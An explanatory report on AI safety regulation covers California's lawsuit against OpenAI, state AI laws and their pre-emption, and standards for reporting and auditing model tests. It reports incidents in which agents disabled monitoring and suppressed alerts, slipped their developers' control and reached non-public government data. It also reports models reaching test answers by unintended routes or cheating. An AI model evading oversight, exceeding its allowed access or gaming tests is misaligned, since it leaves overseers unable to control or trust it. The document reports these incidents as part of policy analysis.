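CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint describes some serious cases, including one in which OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.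 But the total depends on what OpenAI counts as a loss of control, and opening a forbidden web page could count the same as breaking into another company.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals, and would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

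Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own publications. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies might decide to publish less. This is an argument for compulsory disclosure, because under a voluntary system the most candid company can face the greatest legal risk.

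The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. No court has yet ruled on the allegations against OpenAI.

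The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into AI developers. An inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law. A formal complaint or settlement would show more clearly which safety claims the FTC considers deceptive.

### Attempts to displace the state laws

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state laws. In November 2025, supporters proposed adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed the plan, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress passed the bill without it.

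In December, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though the federal government can challenge one in court. The Federal Communications Commission had also begun to ask whether it could override state AI laws, which Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed. When Illinois passed its law in July 2026, Levi and colleagues still described an "emerging patchwork" of state rules.

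Federal rules could replace parts of the state laws. In California and New York, a developer could report incidents under a federal rule instead, if the state accepts that rule as at least roughly equivalent. Illinois would let a federal rule replace more of its law, but only if that rule also required comparable independent audits.

If Congress overrode the three laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have a duty under those laws to publish or follow their frameworks, and the Illinois audits might never begin. Companies' voluntary promises in the White House Accord would remain, and listed companies would still have to obey securities law. General consumer laws, such as the one California is using against OpenAI, might survive, depending on how Congress worded the change.

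### The laws compared

| Law or bill | Who defines the metric | What the developer must publish | Must it announce a change of method? | Who checks | What can follow a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The developer | Its framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Only material changes to the framework, within 30 days | The attorney general; no required audit | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
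| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | The developer, which must describe its approach in detail | The same | The same | A new state office and the attorney general; no required audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| SB 315, Illinois, main duties from 2028 | The developer | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same | An independent auditor each year, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
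| SB 813, California, 2025 proposal | A private certifier approved by the state | Depends on the certifier | Depends on the certifier | The certifier, under the attorney general | Possible loss of certification |
| AB 1405, California, 2025 proposal | Not covered | Nothing; the state publishes a register of auditors | Not covered | The state registers auditors and receives complaints about them | No rule for developers |
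| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, using state-of-the-art methods | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk; the AI Office gets the full report | Changes to the framework, to the AI Office | The Commission, and usually outside evaluators | For misleading the Commission, up to 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

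## Proposed standards for reporting and auditing model tests

The American state laws require developers to summarise their risk tests, but not in enough detail for readers to judge the tests. Illinois will also require audits, but has no scale for rating how much confidence an audit provides. Researchers have proposed two standards that could fill these gaps: STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should publish about a test, and the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an outside audit can establish. Neither sets a pass mark for tests of dangerous abilities.

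### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Version 1 covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
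|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attacker and ability the test concerns, which scores would count as evidence, and an example question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, source of the answer key, and how people or models graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and attempts used |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
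| Baseline | 5 | How human experts scored and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have reversed it, likely near-term progress, time for review before release, and disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, or half a point if it provides only a specified minimum. The information must be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can give it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

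The standard includes a question about which scores would count as evidence, because a test can be informative in only one direction. In an invented example, half of all models are dangerous, and 98% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones score at least 60% on an easy test. A model that scores below 60% has only a 4% chance of being dangerous (0.02 ÷ 0.52), which is strong reassurance. A model that scores 60% or higher has a 66% chance (0.98 ÷ 1.48), which justifies more testing but is only weak evidence of danger.

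STREAM grades how well developers report a test, not the quality of the test itself. A developer could earn full marks for a worthless test by describing it completely, though readers would then have enough information to see that it was worthless.

### STREAM applied to a virology test

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Twenty of the 28 criteria apply to a test with an answer key and a human baseline. The other eight are for tests that use human or AI graders or that have no human baseline. OpenAI's published figures and explanations address several of the 20.

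| STREAM item | Answer for the virology test | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The test informs the High level, which concerns help for novices with known threats | A high score suggests that a novice could get specialist advice |
| Scores that count as evidence | An indicative threshold of 31% | Astra exceeded it, but no single score places a model at High |
| Safeguards | Refusals lower the score; counting them as correct raises it from 55.78% to 63.11% | Refusals hid at most 7.33 percentage points of ability |
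| Human baseline | 36 specialists, with 30.8% at the 78th percentile | Astra outscored most of them |
| Conclusion | OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution | The company chose the stricter classification |

The remaining items cover information that a score doesn't provide. An example question would help readers judge whether the test requires practical judgement or just recall, and the source of the answer key would help them judge whether its answers are right. The number of questions and runs determines the uncertainty. With a hypothetical 300 independent questions and one run, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.6 percentage points, too little to bring Astra's score near the threshold.

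The answer format, prompts, tools and exact model version could matter more, especially if the specialists took a different version of the test. The specialists' time, resources and incentives matter too. If they were rushed or poorly motivated, their scores would be too low, and a threshold based on those scores would make Astra look more dangerous than it is.

Under STREAM, OpenAI's interpretation of its results would state what results would have led to a lower classification and whether the company registered that rule in advance. It would also cover expected improvements over the next few months, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any serious disagreement among them, which the score alone would not show.

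In this case, Astra would fall below the threshold only if the missing details accounted for nearly 25 percentage points of its score. The details matter more for the card's test of correcting laboratory protocols, where Astra scored 41.36% against a threshold of 54%. A better prompt or more attempts might close that gap, so readers who are reassured by the result need to know how hard OpenAI tried to raise the score.

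Uncertainty also matters when a developer compares its own models. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, plans from a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Without a measure of uncertainty for each average, readers can't tell whether Opus 4.6 was really less helpful than Opus 4.5.

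### How three system cards scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, and all three authors then settled disagreements. The companies could comment before publication.

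OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of longer biological questions. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. At least one company partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the study's comparison of best practice, and at least one fully met 8. The companies could therefore improve considerably by copying one another. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation or specific results that would have overturned its conclusion.

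All three companies had used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models find and fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI had the models choose a single correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's designer, SecureBio, later had them identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their limit, which hid the improvement. A reader who didn't know the format could have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

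The study deliberately chose only three reports, which were among the most detailed available, so its results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. STREAM was published after all three reports, so they show how companies reported before the standard existed, not whether they followed it. The three researchers who did the study had helped write STREAM, so other graders might be stricter or more lenient.

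### Four levels of assurance

A complete report can still be false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outsiders verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, led the project. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

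| Level | Length and main access | Can detect | May miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documentation | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to a model's internals, sample logs, decision records, interviews | Careless practice, selective results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
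| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and processes, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

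Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 1% of attacks on its browsing agent succeed. An AAL-1 auditor could attack the agent for three weeks and report whether the results fit the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the developer's tests, search the logs for omitted failures and check that customers use the model that was tested. An AAL-3 auditor could watch for later changes that make the result obsolete. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the developer tries to falsify the logs.

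The levels measure confidence in a finding, not the safety of a model. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are inadequate. An audit can also examine one question in depth and leave the rest of the company unexamined. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, for instance, had the internal data and interviews typical of AAL-2 but did not audit the whole company. OpenAI's embedded assessments likewise cover selected questions. An auditor should therefore state the scope of a conclusion along with its level.

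In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level that existing practice had reached. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but that AAL-3 might become so in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year if serious investment began soon.

The cost estimates for audits, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged more than $5 million an hour. The largest developers should therefore be able to afford audits, though finding enough qualified auditors and protecting trade secrets may be harder.

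Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and could benefit from greater demand for audits. However, the proposal would restrain auditors by requiring cooling-off periods between jobs at auditors and AI companies, and by creating an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

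### Setting the rule before the result

STREAM asks developers to disclose whether they registered their interpretation of a test in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Before testing, a developer would record the model version, questions, number of runs, scoring rule and pass mark in a document. To keep the questions secret, it could publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. An auditor who later saw the document could use the code to confirm that it was the original.

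This makes it harder for a developer to choose a favorable scoring method after seeing the results. If a model has an even chance of passing under each of four independent scoring methods, it has a 94% chance of passing under at least one (1 − 0.5⁴). Real methods often score the same answers and would agree more often, so the advantage would usually be smaller. Developers should still be able to correct a broken test, but they would have to acknowledge the change.

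According to the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested a version without safeguards on running online influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range for a threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but the simulated targets were part of the design, so a developer could say before such a test whether any score would count as evidence. Otherwise, a company can treat low scores as reassuring and dismiss high ones.

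Developers would also need to record every run, including failed and discarded ones. Suppose a model averages 62% on a dangerous-knowledge test, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, and stronger safeguards are required at scores of 60% or more. The lowest of five runs would average about 58.5%, so a developer that published only that run would usually report a score below the threshold. If the developer numbered the runs in advance and kept the raw logs, an auditor could spot the four missing results.

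Developers sometimes have good reason to discard a run, such as a server crash. They could list the discarded runs with reasons and report the score both with and without them. METR did something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol when it published three estimates based on different ways of treating cheating.

### Restating old results

A developer that changes a test can rerun earlier models on the new version, or rescore their logs, and publish both the old and new scores. The SEC asks companies to consider doing much the same when they change business metrics.

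In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised two results on BrowseComp, a web-search test, after an improved checker found more cases in which the model reached answers by unintended routes. In the single-agent test, Anthropic marked three such answers as wrong without rerunning the questions, which reduced the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent test, it found 11 cases, blocked the leaked material and reran the questions. The model still answered eight correctly, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have reduced it to about 85.9%. Readers can make this comparison because Anthropic disclosed how it treated the cases.

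When a developer changes a threshold, it also needs to restate earlier verdicts under the new wording. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons made the threshold harder to reach. He objects that the model's card called this a clarification, although the policy called it a revision. Anthropic could settle whether the change matters in practice by stating whether any earlier model would have received a different verdict under the new wording.

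### A common reference model

Companies could also compare results from different private tests if each company tested the same reference model alongside its own. The reference could be an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, so no company would need access to a rival's systems. In the following invented example, two companies measure how often attacks succeed.

| | Company A | Company B |
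|---|---|---|
| Success rate against its own model | 12% | 6% |
| Success rate against the reference model | 48% | 8% |
| Own model's rate as a share of the reference | 25% | 75% |

Compared with the reference model, Company A's model resists attacks better than Company B's. B's model looks safer only because the attacks in B's test are much weaker, as the reference results show. The ratio could still mislead if A had trained its model against the attacks in its own test. The reference model would also need fixed settings, because a different prompt or tool could change its score.

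Comparing a model with a reference model does not establish how much risk is acceptable. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can hide a gradual rise in danger, which they call "ratcheting". Anthropic's model-by-model judgements on novel weapons carry the same risk. Human baselines or fixed thresholds would limit it. Each new reference model would also need to be used alongside the old one for a while, so that readers could connect the two series of results.

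### Shared standards in 2026

Official work on standards has so far concentrated on methods. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hosted the international network of government AI institutes in December 2025, and NIST (2026) reports that a preliminary consensus emerged on good practice for automated tests. According to Executive Gov, CAISI's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to design, run and apply automated benchmarks for language models. UK AISI reports that France's national AI evaluation institute recommends that evaluators first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Following this advice would make advance registration easier.

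A later NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, offers a framework for evaluating AI systems but no standard list of tests that every system must pass. The compliance adviser Marks (2026) approves, because AI systems and their uses vary too much for one list. He warns that Goodhart's law could apply if organisations turn even this flexible framework into a checklist.

Developers have also cooperated through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the forum's first report on applying safety policies to a specific kind of risk. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that major laboratories share the Virology Capabilities Test through the forum. But o3's results show that scores on a shared test are comparable only if everyone uses the same format.

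SecureBio, an outside tester, ran four of its biology tests on an unreleased model. The model scored higher on the virology test than every other model SecureBio had tested.

### Arguments against uniform metrics

In December 2024, Karnofsky argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature standards could take decades to develop. Nuclear regulators can estimate a limited set of well-defined risks, whereas AI risks are broader and many concern systems that do not yet exist. He proposed that companies release early safety commitments, test them in practice and improve them, as they would the first version of a software product. In his view, critics should then focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve open questions.

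Karnofsky's case against waiting remains strong, but revision alone is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between February and July 2026, and critics objected that some changes weakened it. A test that misses a rare danger may also produce no warning for years, whereas software developers hear quickly from customers when a product fails. Standard reporting can support his approach by showing what each revision changed. STREAM itself was labeled version 1, with updates expected.

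Requiring all companies to run the same tests is riskier than requiring them to report results in the same way. If regulators had required the single-answer virology test in early 2025, companies might have kept using it after it stopped distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. A required test could have an expiry date, or companies could run it alongside newer ones. Auditors could also choose some of the tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, so that a company could not prepare for a single known test.

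Published questions can leak into training data, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, and models then score well from memory. A standard can require test makers to publish a few example questions and keep the rest secret. Outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they never see, so an independent expert would need to review the full set.

Some details would also help attackers, such as a successful method for getting past a biology filter. STREAM lets a company withhold dangerous details like this. The company can still publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the pass mark, because these reveal little about how to repeat the attack.
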